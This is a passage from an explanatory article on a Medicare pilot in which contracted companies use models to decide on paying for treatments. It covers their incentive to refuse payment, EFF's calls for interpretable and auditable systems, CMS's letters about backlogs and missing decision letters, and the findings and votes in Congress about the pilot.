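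A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, since CMS chose services it suspected of waste. But the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves by not paying for treatments. They lose the payment if a patient wins on appeal, and EFF found that a poor quality score cuts their pay by only 5% to 10%. An interpretable model would not remove the incentive to refuse. It might make the incentive's effect easier to spot, if outsiders could see the limits a company had set and ask why they were so strict.

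EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) argues that systems supporting important government decisions must be "interpretable, explainable and auditable". The public can't yet judge whether the companies' models meet any part of this standard. EFF had asked for tests of accuracy and bias, but its list of the records released by early December includes none for the companies' models. The list does include the agency's rules for auditing the companies and the applications of all 66 firms that wanted to take part.

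The records have already shown how CMS supervises the companies. Between January and March, it sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing decision letters and patterns of refusal, according to Hanson's November Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. One company in Arizona had sent no decision letters by late February. Patients who have not received a decision letter cannot contest the decision, however simple the rule behind it. The companies that replied to CMS mostly blamed the rushed start. Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish whether any patient lost treatment that they needed.

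Congress may settle the matter before any court does. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the document launching the pilot in effect transferred some payment decisions to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress first. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot in June, but that bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December 2026. Unless Congress intervenes, the pilot will continue until the end of 2031.
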